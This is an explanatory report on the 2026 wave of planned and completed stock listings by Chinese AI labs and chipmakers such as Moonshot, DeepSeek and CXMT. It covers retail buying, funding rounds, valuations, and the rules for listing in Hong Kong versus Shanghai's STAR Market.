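# The rush of Chinese AI labs to the stock market in 2026 and the retail buying around it

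## What happened in July 2026

In July 2026 news organizations reported that Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, two of China's best-known AI labs (companies that train their own large AI models), were preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. Two competing labs, Zhipu and MiniMax, had been trading in Hong Kong since January. Also in July, nearly ten million investor accounts applied for shares in CXMT, a maker of memory chips, and the price climbed to more than five times its starting level on the first day of trading in Shanghai. The evidence for the CXMT buying is stronger than the evidence for the two labs' plans, though the press tended to report them together as a rush of Chinese AI companies to the stock market, with small investors following. CXMT and the Shanghai exchange documented the orders and trading, while the reports about Moonshot and DeepSeek relied on unnamed people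 describing private discussions.

### Shares, IPOs and their buyers

A share is a fraction of the ownership of a company, and its holder can sell it to any willing buyer. Most young companies belong only to their founders, some of their staff, and the funds or larger firms that invested through private deals. In an initial public offering, or IPO, the company, sometimes together with its early backers, sells shares to the public at a fixed price. Some days later, the shares start trading on an exchange, where the price changes as investors buy and sell. From then on, investors pay each other for the shares, and the company receives money only if it issues more.

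In August, the robot maker Unitree took orders for its IPO. It offered about 40.4 million shares at 150.80 yuan (about $22) each to raise about 6.1 billion yuan, according to Xinhua's *China's robot maker Unitree opens IPO subscription after strong preliminary demand* (2026). Those shares amounted to 10 percent of the company after the sale, so the price implied a value of roughly 61 billion yuan for the whole company.

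Institutional investors are funds, banks and insurers that buy shares. Retail investors are individuals investing their own money, and they have less say in the terms. In Shanghai, institutions bid before the sale opens, and their bids help set the price. Retail investors can then order only at that price. China Daily's *Unitree Robotics to launch STAR Market IPO* (2026) gives August 5 as the date for Unitree's bidding and August 10 for orders. In Hong Kong, a company can also line up a few large buyers, known as cornerstone investors, in advance. UOB, a Singapore bank, noted that MiniMax had secured Alibaba and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority as cornerstone investors.

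Retail orders make news partly because private investors have so much influence on mainland markets. Analysts cited in TVB News' *Are Chinese markets seeing a boom in IPO or a bubble?* said these investors drive much of Shanghai's market.

### The companies

Moonshot AI, based in Beijing, makes the Kimi chatbot and the models behind it. It sells chatbot subscriptions and licenses its technology to businesses. Yang Zhilin, a former Tsinghua University professor who had also worked at Meta and Google, co-founded the company in early 2023. He took its Chinese name from Pink Floyd's album *The Dark Side of the Moon*.

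DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, was also founded in 2023. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, runs High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns it. In 2025 DeepSeek surprised the industry with a model that nearly matched the best American ones using far less computing power. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that the company's managers have told potential investors that research will come before short-term sales, an unusual message from a company heading for the stock market.

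Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, is another Beijing lab and makes the GLM models. MiniMax competes with it directly. In mid-July each had a model among the five most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose between models from different suppliers.

CXMT and Unitree, the two manufacturers in the story, are not AI labs. CXMT, short for ChangXin Memory Technologies, started in the eastern city of Hefei in 2016 and makes DRAM, the working memory in phones, personal computers and the servers that run AI. Its share of the world DRAM market rose from 4 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to 8 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to Yicai's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest* (2026). Investors treat it as an AI stock because AI data centers need so much memory. Unitree, based in Hangzhou, builds humanoid and four-legged robots. It sold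 5,632 humanoids and 33,294 four-legged robots from 2023 to 2025, according to its prospectus for investors.

### From January to July

The year's listings began in Hong Kong. Biren, a Shanghai designer of AI chips, started trading on January 2 and closed almost 76 percent above its IPO price (Fortune, 2026). Zhipu followed on January 8 (FXStreet, 2026) and MiniMax on January 9. Zhipu's opening was fairly quiet, while MiniMax more than doubled, according to The Exchange Asia's *MiniMax Stock Doubles In Hong Kong Trading Debut*. By then, MiniMax and Biren had each attracted more than 400,000 retail investors, according to Caixin Global (2026).

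By late May, labs, chipmakers and internet platforms were all hurrying to raise money (Caixin Global, 2026). The memory makers CXMT and Yangtze Memory moved their listing plans forward that month, and the labs Moonshot and StepFun went ahead with large private funding rounds. DeepSeek closed its first round of outside money in June.

Yicai reported on July 9 that CXMT had launched its IPO on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies, and would take orders on July 16.

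Bloomberg next reported that DeepSeek was considering an IPO. Semafor's *DeepSeek reportedly weighs IPO amid zeal for Chinese low-cost tech* (2026) carried the news on the evening of July 14, New York time, and it was widely reported by July 15. As summarized in TechNode's *DeepSeek may file mainland IPO application this year* (2026), people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that DeepSeek was talking to accountants and bankers about a mainland IPO, might file its application before the end of 2026 and hoped to start trading in 2027. They warned that the timetable could change. According to Capacity's *DeepSeek eyes $74bn valuation in fresh funding round ahead of China IPO* (2026), Reuters's own sources said DeepSeek was in early preparations for a listing on the STAR Market and had an internal target of filing in 2026.

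Two news agencies reported much the same outline, which is some evidence for it, although they may have spoken to the same people. The number of headlines is a poor guide to how well supported the story is, because reports can rely on one another. *DeepSeek IPO looms as it chases a $71bn valuation* (Dina, 2026) opened by stating flatly that DeepSeek was getting ready to go public, but relied on Bloomberg for the listing plan.

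On Thursday, July 16, Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) that anyone may download. *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026) called it the largest downloadable model ever released and reported that, by Moonshot's account, it performed competitively with Anthropic's Fable 5, then perhaps the strongest model open to the public. On Friday, Zhipu's shares fell almost 30 percent in Hong Kong. The fall showed people who had invested in one Chinese lab that they could lose money when another did well, and they could not yet buy shares in Moonshot.

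CXMT also took orders for its IPO on Thursday. *CXMT's mega IPO draws frenzy from retail investors to DeepSeek founder's fund* (Liu, 2026) reported that Liang's fund was among the interested buyers. Liang's own company was reportedly planning to list on the STAR Market, where CXMT was selling its shares. A day later, *Chinese memory giant CXMT oversubscribed 212 times in mega Shanghai IPO* (Liu, 2026) reported the figure of nearly ten million accounts. But a Reuters story, published by DealStreetAsia as *CXMT'S $8.6b Shanghai IPO reflects investor caution amid tech selloff*, described the same orders as a sign of caution, because most recent Chinese IPOs had drawn far more orders per share offered.

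On July 18, China's PEdaily wrote about the possible timing of a Moonshot IPO. Bloomberg followed with a fuller account on July 19, which ChinaTechNews.com republished as *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). Bloomberg's unnamed sources said Moonshot had sent its investors a shareholder resolution asking them to approve a Hong Kong listing, and that the IPO could come within six months. This report is firmer than Bloomberg's on DeepSeek because it describes a document sent to people outside the company, any of whom could contradict a false account of it.

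Moonshot was preparing to go public before K3 came out, according to Bloomberg, though the article's opening lines suggest that K3's success prompted the IPO. The lab had been considering a Hong Kong listing since earlier in the year and had held talks with two investment banks, China International Capital and Goldman Sachs. K3 probably made conditions better for a listing that was already coming.

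On July 25 Fan and Li reported that DeepSeek had told some prospective investors it was suspending a second private funding round, days after remarks attributed to Liang about China's lag behind the United States spread online. Their sources said this was partly because Liang was annoyed by reports of the remarks. As far as Fan and Li knew, DeepSeek was still preparing for its IPO. But investors who had expected to sign within days now had no date for doing so, and the listing was not expected until 2027.

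CXMT began trading on Monday, July 27. It closed 466 percent above its IPO price, and its market value of more than 3.2 trillion yuan made it the most valuable company on the mainland exchanges, according to People's Daily's *China's leading memory chipmaker CXMT surges 466 pct after blockbuster IPO* (2026). Unitree announced the launch of its IPO on Thursday, July 30.

### How Fortune and CNA told the story

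On July 23, Fortune's Asia editor, Nicholas Gordon, wrote in *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush* that both labs were headed for an IPO, "according to media reports, at least" (Gordon, 2026). Moonshot was reportedly preparing to list in Hong Kong within six months, and DeepSeek was aiming for the STAR Market as early as the second quarter of 2027. Gordon also discussed other companies that were listing or hoping to, including CXMT and Unitree. He suggested that firms China regards as national champions go to a mainland exchange first, while the large internet companies go to Hong Kong.

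Gordon carefully marked the plans as hearsay. But Bloomberg had reported that Moonshot might list in six months at the soonest, and Gordon wrote "within six months," which sounds more like a deadline. A reader who took it as one would expect the shares by late January 2027.

On July 30, the Singapore broadcaster CNA published *China's AI IPO wave fuels retail frenzy as investors anticipate more listings* (2026). According to its summary, the wave of AI listings was attracting renewed interest from investors, while Chinese AI firms sought fresh capital to fund their growth and many still operated at a loss.

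CXMT, the memory chipmaker that drew the crowd of buyers in July, expected a net profit of 50 to 57 billion yuan for the first half of 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's memory chipmaker CXMT surges 531 pct in record-breaking debut* (2026). Investors who ordered its shares at the IPO price were buying into a very profitable manufacturer during a memory shortage. This is a different bet from buying into a lab that spends more than it earns, even if both are called AI companies.

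### What was settled by the end of July

By the end of July, CXMT had sold its shares, tallied the orders and traded for a week, while Zhipu and MiniMax had been trading for more than six months. China's securities regulator had approved Unitree's IPO in a decision dated July 1, but investors could not place orders until August 10, and Gordon (2026) reported its first day of trading on August 19. Small investors therefore could not buy Unitree's shares in July, when they were supposedly chasing robot stocks.

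No listing application from Moonshot or DeepSeek had come to light by July 31. A company applying to list must submit its accounts and a description of its business, and until it publishes them, outsiders have no audited revenue figures, share count or price. Neither lab had confirmed its plans to Bloomberg. Moonshot's representatives did not answer a request for comment made outside business hours, and DeepSeek did not immediately respond to questions about its fundraising.

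Moonshot seems to have applied about six weeks after the first reports. TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing* (2026) dated the application to the week of September 3, and The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* credited the news to the Chinese outlet LatePost. Because the filing was confidential, the public still had no prospectus.

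## Why the labs want public money

The usual explanation for the rush starts from the cost of computing. It has five steps:

1. Each generation of leading AI models needs much more computing power than the one before.
2. The labs' revenue does not cover the cost.
3. American rivals can raise far more money.
4. Private investors cannot fill the gap.
5. The labs therefore have to sell shares to the public.

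The claims about computing and American money are well supported, and the claim about revenue probably is too. The claim about private investors is weak, because in 2026 they gave Moonshot and DeepSeek considerably more than either lab first asked for.

### The cost of computing power

A lab needs computing power to train a model and then to answer customers' requests. In July, Moonshot ran short of computing power for answering requests. Demand for Kimi K3 was so high that the company temporarily stopped taking new subscriptions, according to Curry (2026), in *Moonshot AI Eyes IPO as Kimi K3 Drives ARR to $300M*. K3 has over a trillion more parameters than the next-largest downloadable model, DeepSeek's V4 Pro, and a model that size takes a lot of hardware just to hold in memory.

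The pause is good evidence that Moonshot lacked chips that week, but weaker evidence that it lacked money, since a lab with plenty of cash can still wait months for hardware, particularly in China, where US rules block sales of the best chips. Running a model can also eventually pay for itself if the price of a subscription exceeds the cost of serving it, but the lab has to pay for training before anyone has bought anything.

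Training costs will probably rise steeply. An unnamed industry analyst interviewed by Shanghai Securities News believed that DeepSeek was already training models of more than 2 trillion parameters, and expected most leading Chinese models to reach 5 to 8 trillion in 2027. Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) says that spending on computing could then rise several times over. It also mentions earlier reports that DeepSeek is building a large data center in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. The forecast is one analyst's guess, but the reported data center suggests that DeepSeek also expects its computing needs to grow.

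DeepSeek is the obvious counterexample, having become famous for training good models cheaply. Grace Shao, an analyst quoted in *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026), described the Chinese labs as short of computing power, capital and talent, and therefore careful with all three. Thrift lowers the cost of a model of a given quality, but it doesn't lower a lab's total bill if the lab spends the savings on a bigger model, as K3 suggests labs do.

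### What the labs earn

Moonshot's annualized recurring revenue, meaning the latest month's subscription and usage revenue multiplied by twelve, rose from $200 million in April to $300 million in June. The figures come from a Bloomberg report that ChinaTechNews.com republished as *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026). By its own unaudited count, Moonshot therefore took in about $25 million in June. One person familiar with the company told Bloomberg that daily sales had grown at least sixfold since K3 came out. If that growth was from June's level and lasted, annualized revenue would be around $1.8 billion, but sales in the first days after a popular launch are a poor predictor of sales over the following year.

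Low prices hold down the Chinese labs' revenue. A million tokens of output, roughly 750,000 words, cost $50 on Anthropic's Fable and $15 on K3. Gordon gives prices of $4.40 for Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and $0.87 for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Chinese labs accept thin margins to win customers. They also let anyone download most of their models and run them on other hardware, and a lab may earn nothing from a heavy user who does this.

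Neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek has published accounts, so the shortfall in revenue is an inference, though a fairly safe one. The listed Chinese labs lose money, and so do American labs that charge much more. *Anthropic is targeting an IPO the size of the largest ever* (Stanciuc, 2026) put Anthropic's loss for 2025 at almost $42 billion. When Anthropic filed for its IPO in October, *Anthropic files for its IPO* (Primack, 2026) likewise attributed the need for new investment to spending that was outpacing even massive revenue.

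### How much American labs can raise

OpenAI closed a $122 billion private round early in 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to *Anthropic races ahead of OpenAI to listing line* (Mawson, 2026). Anthropic raised $65 billion privately in May at a valuation of $965 billion.

Anthropic's shares then began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19. The next day, Anthropic (2026) announced that the IPO had raised about $93.5 billion at $83 a share. About $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who sold stock. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price in a private sale. Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* that the price valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The previous record IPO, by the rocket company SpaceX, was also in 2026. Stanciuc gives its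 size as $75 billion and Gordon as $85.7 billion, perhaps because Gordon's figure includes extra shares sold by the banks running the offering.

OpenAI has stayed private so far. It filed confidentially for an IPO in June, and its finance chief told staff in August that it would be a public company in 2027, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI即将完成300亿美元融资，估值1.25万亿美元*, a Chinese summary of reporting by CNBC. In September investors offered it money at a valuation of $1.2 trillion, while the company thought it was worth $1.5 trillion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*. The same month its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was an "ill-advised" moment for an IPO. By late October OpenAI was seeking up to $30 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion from investors in the United Arab Emirates and the American fund Coatue. Sources described the deal as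 a bridge to an IPO, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, reported on November 6 that the company had raised $11 billion. A figure of $15 billion appeared six days later, but it came from a social media post by Kalshi, a prediction market.

Chinese labs have far less funding than American ones, but whether this forces them to list depends on how closely they have to match American spending. Moonshot released K3 before it had closed its largest known funding round, and the model still came near the best American ones. US officials accuse Moonshot of training K3 partly on the outputs of American models, which would have saved it some of the cost. OpenAI's $122 billion also shows that a lab can raise a very large sum without listing.

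### What private investors have paid

Investors value a private company much as they valued Unitree at its IPO, by multiplying the price per share by the total number of shares. Journalists sometimes quote the value before the new money arrives (pre-money) and sometimes the value after (post-money). If a company worth $90 million sells $10 million of new shares, its pre-money value is $90 million and its post-money value is $100 million.

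Investors valued Moonshot at about $4 billion in December 2025, and later at $20 billion. *Moonshot AI seeks $30bn valuation, 7x jump in six months* (Dina, 2026) reported that by June 8 the lab was seeking $2 billion at a valuation of $30 billion, in its third round in six months. Reports of the valuation differed as the round neared its close. On July 22, *China's Moonshot AI accelerates fundraising push ahead of planned IPO* (Jiang, 2026) put it at $30 billion, while *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise* (Dina, 2026) put it at $31.5 billion. A week later, Bloomberg reported $35 billion. The figures may differ because only some sources counted the new money and because the round kept growing. Moonshot first sought $1 billion to $2 billion and raised $3.5 billion, nearly twelve years of revenue at June's rate.

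Moonshot AI went straight back to investors for a last round before its IPO. TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly opens pre-IPO round at $50 billion valuation* (2026) reported the start of the round on August 5. By October 6 the valuation had reached $50 billion, according to Euronews' *Moonshot AI eyes Hong Kong IPO after $50 billion valuation* (2026). It had risen roughly twelvefold in ten months.

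DeepSeek raised about $7.4 billion in its first round of outside funding in June and began seeking another 50 billion yuan in July. The second round was due to close by the end of August but took longer, partly because some investors balked at the valuation of about 500 billion yuan ($75 billion), according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Considers Doubling Funding Round to $15 Billion* (2026), a summary of CNBC's reporting. Even so, DeepSeek favored government and corporate money and turned away funds that had raised their capital from individuals, so private savers could not invest through those funds.

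On October 22 the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepSeek had completed its round at $15 billion, nearly double the original target, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026). Gonzalez (2026), in *China’s AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B*, ranked it among China's biggest private rounds ever. Shanghai Securities News, however, wrote the same day that it expected the deal to close within days. DeepSeek did not comment.

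| Date in 2026 | Lab | Amount raised | Valuation | Type of sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the year | OpenAI | $122 billion | $852 billion | Private |
| May | Anthropic | $65 billion | $965 billion | Private |
| June | DeepSeek | $7.4 billion | About $52 billion | Private |
| July | Moonshot | $3.5 billion | $35 billion | Private |
| October | DeepSeek | About $15 billion (reported) | About $75 billion before the new money | Private |
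| November | OpenAI | $11 billion (reported) | $1.25 trillion | Private |
| November | Anthropic | $117.6 billion | About $1.5 trillion | IPO and private sale |

Anthropic raised more than five times as much in November as DeepSeek did in both its rounds. But Chinese private investors do not seem to have been short of money for these two labs, since both comfortably beat their targets. The stock exchanges were not clearly a richer source. CXMT's IPO in July raised a little over $8 billion. Hong Kong's largest IPO of the year up to late July, by the Apple supplier Luxshare, raised $3.1 billion, according to Gordon. DeepSeek's October round was bigger than these two IPOs combined.

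A better version of the argument is that the labs need to list partly to keep private money coming. People who buy into a "pre-IPO" round at $50 billion are presumably counting on an IPO, which would let them sell to the public in a year or two. If Moonshot announced that it would stay private for good, some of them would probably want a lower price or not invest at all. This is a plausible account of Moonshot, whose investors were considering its IPO plans while it raised money from them. It fits DeepSeek less well because of the terms its first investors accepted.

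### Working out DeepSeek's value from a luggage maker's filing

DeepSeek has never announced its June round. The best public evidence for the price comes from Anhui Korrun, a Chinese luggage maker. A Korrun subsidiary had put 40 million yuan into a fund run by the investment firm Monolith. Because Korrun is listed, it disclosed the investment to its stock exchange on July 16. Reuters reported the filing in *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026), carried by AsiaOne.

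The fund spent 2.9 billion yuan on an indirect stake of 0.8265 percent in DeepSeek. At that price, the whole company would cost about 350.9 billion yuan, or about $52 billion at the exchange rate of the time (around 6.75 yuan to the dollar).

A second company, Jiuan Medical, disclosed that it invested 750 million yuan through a different firm, Shixiang Capital, for a stake of about 0.21 percent. That implies a valuation of about 357 billion yuan, though because the stake is rounded to two decimal places, the valuation could be anywhere from about 349 to 366 billion. Korrun's figure falls within that range, so the two companies seem to have paid the same price.

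Press figures for the same round are closer than they look. The $67 billion in AsiaOne's headline is in Singapore dollars, as is the $45.2 billion in the headline about Moonshot, which Bloomberg valued at 35 billion US dollars. Gordon wrote that DeepSeek's valuation was "north of $50 billion," which agrees with the filing. The Chinese financial site 金融界 published two different figures on the same day in September. Its *传DeepSeek聘请中信证券筹备科创板IPO* (2026) gave a post-money value of more than 350 billion yuan, while its *知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO* (2026) gave nearly 400 billion. The filings support the lower figure. The higher one may come from mistaking 350 billion for the pre-money value and adding the roughly 50 billion raised.

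Even that number needs care because, as Reuters pointed out, the two companies had not specified whether their funds bought new or existing shares, or what rights came with them. If most outside investors bought shares with no votes, as the next reports suggest, valuing the whole company at the price of those shares probably undervalues the founder's shares, which do carry votes.

### Why DeepSeek took money it may not have needed

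Gordon said in July that DeepSeek "doesn't really need external funds," because Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, could pay for years of research. The make-up of DeepSeek's first outside round, in June, gives this some support. Liang, the founder, put in 20 billion of the roughly 51 billion yuan himself, or almost 40 percent. Tencent, the internet company, added about 10 billion, and the battery maker CATL and its affiliates about 5 billion, according to the list in 金融界.

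The Information reported, according to Gordon, that commercial investors in DeepSeek such as Tencent, the retailer JD.com and CATL agreed not to sell for five years and received no voting rights. A state vehicle, the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, invested directly and received voting rights without the five-year restriction. DeepSeek could hardly have imposed these conditions on Tencent if it had been desperate for cash. The state fund's votes carry little weight, because its 0.98 billion yuan would have bought less than 0.3 percent of DeepSeek at the price in Korrun's filing. Its voting rights and freedom to sell look more like a courtesy to the government, or a condition the government set, than a transfer of control.

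Other accounts put more weight on costs. Reuters's sources said DeepSeek had dropped its resistance to outside investors to fund computing capacity and improve employee benefits, and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek eyes US$70 billion valuation and Shanghai IPO*, also blamed surging computing costs. These accounts are compatible with Gordon's. High-Flyer may well have been able to keep DeepSeek going at its old size, but the 100 billion yuan that DeepSeek reportedly raised in October was five times what Liang had contributed in June. Even a rich founder is unlikely to want to fund a lab planning to spend on that scale alone.

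#### Keeping researchers

金融界 reported that DeepSeek had been losing researchers to ByteDance, Xiaomi and other competitors. On September 7, DeepSeek announced that it would add 150 people to a staff of about 300. Rivals had been offering stock options, which give employees the right to buy shares later at a price fixed now and so pay off if the company's value rises. If a company has never sold shares to outsiders, nobody can say what its options are worth. A funding round sets a price for the shares, and an IPO lets employees sell theirs on the stock market, usually after a waiting period.

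This motive explains why DeepSeek might want an IPO even with money in the bank, and probably explains much of its decision to accept outside investors, but it can't explain the size of the October round. A small sale would have been enough to put a price on the options. The $15 billion round came to about $50 million per employee at the time, so most of the money must be for computers.

#### Letting early investors sell

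Venture funds eventually have to return money to their own backers, and a rise in a private company's valuation does not help them until somebody buys their shares. Investors who bought into Moonshot at $4 billion had a paper gain of somewhat less than twelvefold by October, after new shares diluted their stakes. A Hong Kong listing is their most straightforward way to turn that gain into cash.

If the five-year restriction on DeepSeek's commercial investors runs from June 2026 and still applies after an IPO, they cannot sell until the middle of 2031, even if the company lists in 2027. The state fund could sell sooner, but it holds only 0.3 percent, and DeepSeek seems unlikely to go public for its sake.

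#### Getting a price while prices are high

Investors in private labs look at listed ones to judge what to pay. Zhipu's market value passed 1 trillion Hong Kong dollars ($127.6 billion) at times before K3 came out, as Gordon reported, more than twice Moonshot's value even in October. As long as the public values one Chinese lab so highly, the next can ask for a high price too. A lab that waits risks a rival listing first at a disappointing price, or a listed rival's shares collapsing, as Zhipu's did within days of K3's release.

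American labs face the same problem. Anthropic's IPO valuation fell short of the $2 trillion that some had expected, and investors can now use the IPO price to argue about what OpenAI is worth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). The comparison became more favorable to OpenAI soon afterward, when Anthropic's shares passed $110 on December 1. For Moonshot and DeepSeek, this motive is a guess from the timing of their plans, but it explains the hurry better than computing costs do. A lab that can raise billions privately could put off its IPO for years if it only wanted money.

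## Where a Chinese AI lab can list: Hong Kong or Shanghai

A Chinese AI lab that wants to go public has two realistic choices, the Hong Kong exchange and the STAR Market in Shanghai. The United States used to be a third, but a lawyer quoted in ION Analytics' *Chinese regulators tighten red-chip IPOs control to close longstanding loopholes* described the gate to US listings as "basically locked up for now." The law firm Han Kun, using the regulator's data, counted 12 Chinese listings in the US in 2025, down from 55 in 2024.

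A company registered on the mainland can sell shares in both Shanghai and Hong Kong. Investors call its mainland shares A-shares and its Hong Kong shares H-shares. Either sale needs the consent of the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), the national securities regulator, so a lab cannot avoid mainland oversight by choosing Hong Kong.

### The Hong Kong route

Hong Kong's main board normally requires companies to have profits or substantial revenue. In March 2023 the exchange added Chapter 18C, a set of rules for "specialist technology companies" that may have neither. HKEX's *Listing of Specialist Technology Companies* names five eligible industries, including next-generation information technology, the category that best fits an AI lab. Thirteen companies listed under Chapter 18C in the first half of 2026 and raised HK$29.8 billion (about $3.8 billion), according to KPMG's *Chinese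 Mainland and Hong Kong IPO Markets* (2026). No companies listed under the chapter in the first half of 2025.

The size test depends on revenue. According to MinterEllison's *The Hong Kong Stock Exchange welcomes Specialist Technology Companies* (2023), a company with at least HK$250 million (about $32 million) of revenue in its latest audited year counts as "commercial," and any other applicant as "pre-commercial." At first, a commercial company needed an expected market value of at least HK$6 billion, and a pre-commercial one HK$10 billion. In September 2024 the exchange and Hong Kong's securities regulator lowered these minimums to HK$4 billion and HK$8 billion until August 31, 2027. The leading labs easily meet them. Moonshot's private valuation of $50 billion is nearly fifty times the higher minimum.

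An applicant also needs a track record of three financial years and substantial investment from experienced, independent investors. Moonshot, founded in early 2023, meets the three-year requirement only if the exchange counts its short first year. In KPMG's list of the largest IPOs, MiniMax's shares carry a P, the exchange's marker for a pre-commercial company. A lab can therefore list in Hong Kong with very little revenue.

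The process has five main steps:

1. The company hires a bank to sponsor the listing and files an application with a draft prospectus.
2. It registers the planned sale with the CSRC.
3. The exchange's listing committee examines the application at a hearing.
4. The company publishes a near-final prospectus, and its banks collect orders from institutions.
5. Retail investors place their orders, and trading starts a few days later.

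Registration with the CSRC is compulsory. China Daily's *China to issue first fine for overseas listing rule breach* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the regulator proposed its first fine for breaking this rule. Zhong Guo Liang Tou, a food company from Heilongjiang province, had reached Nasdaq through a merger without registering, and Nasdaq suspended its shares within hours. The company, its executives and its advisers faced penalties of 5.2 million yuan (about $760,000). A lab raising billions could easily afford such a fine, so the regulator's main power is its ability to withhold registration.

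A lab applying in Hong Kong can keep its application secret until after the hearing. Chapter 18C applicants already had this option when the exchange extended it to every new applicant on July 24, 2026, according to HKEX's *Exchange Publishes Consultation Conclusions on Proposals to Enhance Listing Competitiveness* (2026). Most respondents to the exchange's consultation welcomed the change, but 12 percent opposed it, and some argued that investors would have less time to study a company. The exchange replied in its *Listing Framework Competitiveness Review* (2026) that the near-final prospectus is more reliable than the first draft.

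The objection is especially strong for AI labs. Biren, Iluvatar, Zhipu and MiniMax, the four AI companies that listed in January, took about three weeks to go from their hearings to trading, according to Caixin's *Global Capital, Chinese AI Converge in Hong Kong* (2026). At that pace, investors would have about three weeks at most to study Moonshot's first public accounts.

The July reform also raised the number of votes each of a founder's shares can carry from 10 to 20, in companies worth at least HK$40 billion when they list. The extra votes matter most to founders who have sold much of their company in private rounds.

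### The Shanghai route

A mainland IPO starts with supervised preparation, which English-language reports call tutoring, coaching or counseling. The company hires a securities firm, registers with the CSRC's local office, and spends some months getting its accounts, controls and directors ready for public ownership. The registration is public, so for DeepSeek it would be the first official evidence of an IPO.

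The company then applies to the exchange under one of the STAR Market's listing tests, some of which do not require profits. *A New Gold Rush Begins in China's Hard Tech Sector* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) lists the minimums for the second test as a valuation of 1.5 billion yuan and annual revenue of 200 million yuan, and for the fourth as 3 billion and 300 million. The fifth test requires a valuation of 4 billion yuan (about $590 million) but has no revenue minimum. Instead, the applicant has to show that its research has produced results and that the market for them is large.

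After a biotech company listed under the fifth test in June 2023, no other company did until the CSRC's chairman, Wu Qing, announced in June 2025 that such listings would resume. Wu also announced a growth tier, a section of the STAR Market for companies without profits. The exchange opened it on July 13, 2025, and moved 32 loss-making companies into it. Investors can tell from the growth tier that a company is unprofitable, but a company still has to pass one of the listing tests to get in.

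The 2025 policy opened the fifth test to AI companies in principle, but the Shanghai Stock Exchange did not publish detailed rules for AI labs until June 18, 2026. The exchange's Guideline No. 10 (*上海证券交易所发行上市审核规则适用指引第10号*) covers companies that develop large AI models themselves or sell services and applications based on them. An applicant must show a clear technical lead or be in charge of a major national AI project. Its evidence should include the size, abilities and safety of its models, and their rankings over the past year in leading Chinese and foreign evaluations. It must also have at least one large language model product operating at scale and "clear commercialisation arrangements," as the South China Morning Post reported.

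Rankings are easier to manipulate than audited revenue, because a lab can tune a model for familiar evaluations. The guideline also matters less to most of the labs than its title suggests. The fourth test requires revenue of 300 million yuan. MiniMax had about 380 million yuan ($53.4 million) in the first nine months of 2025, and Moonshot would earn enough in two months at June's rate. DeepSeek, whose revenue is unknown, probably has the most to gain from the fifth test.

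Once the exchange accepts an application, its staff send the company written questions, and a listing committee votes. The CSRC then decides whether to register the IPO. Unitree had the committee's approval by mid-June 2026 and the CSRC's by July 1. Global Times' *China's top securities regulator to expand support for IPOs in AI field* (2026) described Unitree's review as one of the year's fastest in China.

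### How the routes compare

| | Hong Kong, Chapter 18C | Shanghai, STAR Market |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum value for a company without profits | HK$4 billion with revenue of HK$250 million, otherwise HK$8 billion | 1.5 or 3 billion yuan with enough revenue, 4 billion yuan with no minimum revenue |
| First look at the accounts | After the hearing, if the company files confidentially | Normally when the exchange accepts the application |
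| Recent speed | About three weeks from hearing to trading | About a year from the start of preparation to trading |
| Currency raised | Hong Kong dollars | Yuan |
| Individuals who can order in the IPO | Anyone with a Hong Kong brokerage account | Mainland investors who meet wealth and experience rules |

The times in the table cover different parts of the process. CXMT and Unitree both began preparing in July 2025. CXMT started trading just over a year later, and Unitree took investors' orders after nearly thirteen months. Both had strong official backing, so a lab without it would probably wait longer. In Hong Kong the final stage takes only weeks, but the wait before it can be long. KPMG counted more than 500 active applications there in late June, including confidential ones, compared with 57 on the STAR Market.

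The public has more time to examine a company that applies to list in Shanghai. The exchange normally publishes the draft prospectus when it accepts the application, and later publishes its questions and the company's answers. Competitors can read these documents too, so a lab that wants to hide its costs and customers for as long as possible will prefer Hong Kong.

The currency a lab raises affects where it can spend the money. Yuan raised in Shanghai can pay for Chinese data centers and salaries, but spending it abroad would mean going through China's currency controls. Hong Kong dollars convert freely, which would suit Moonshot. In September it was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about hosting Kimi K3 on their cloud services, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot Files Confidential Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026).

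#### Who can buy, and when

When the STAR Market opened in 2019, the exchange limited it to individuals with at least 500,000 yuan (about $74,000) in their accounts and two years of trading experience. This rule excludes most Chinese savers, but nearly ten million accounts still applied for shares in CXMT. Hong Kong has no equivalent wealth rule for ordinary shares, but mainland savers cannot freely move money there to buy into an IPO.

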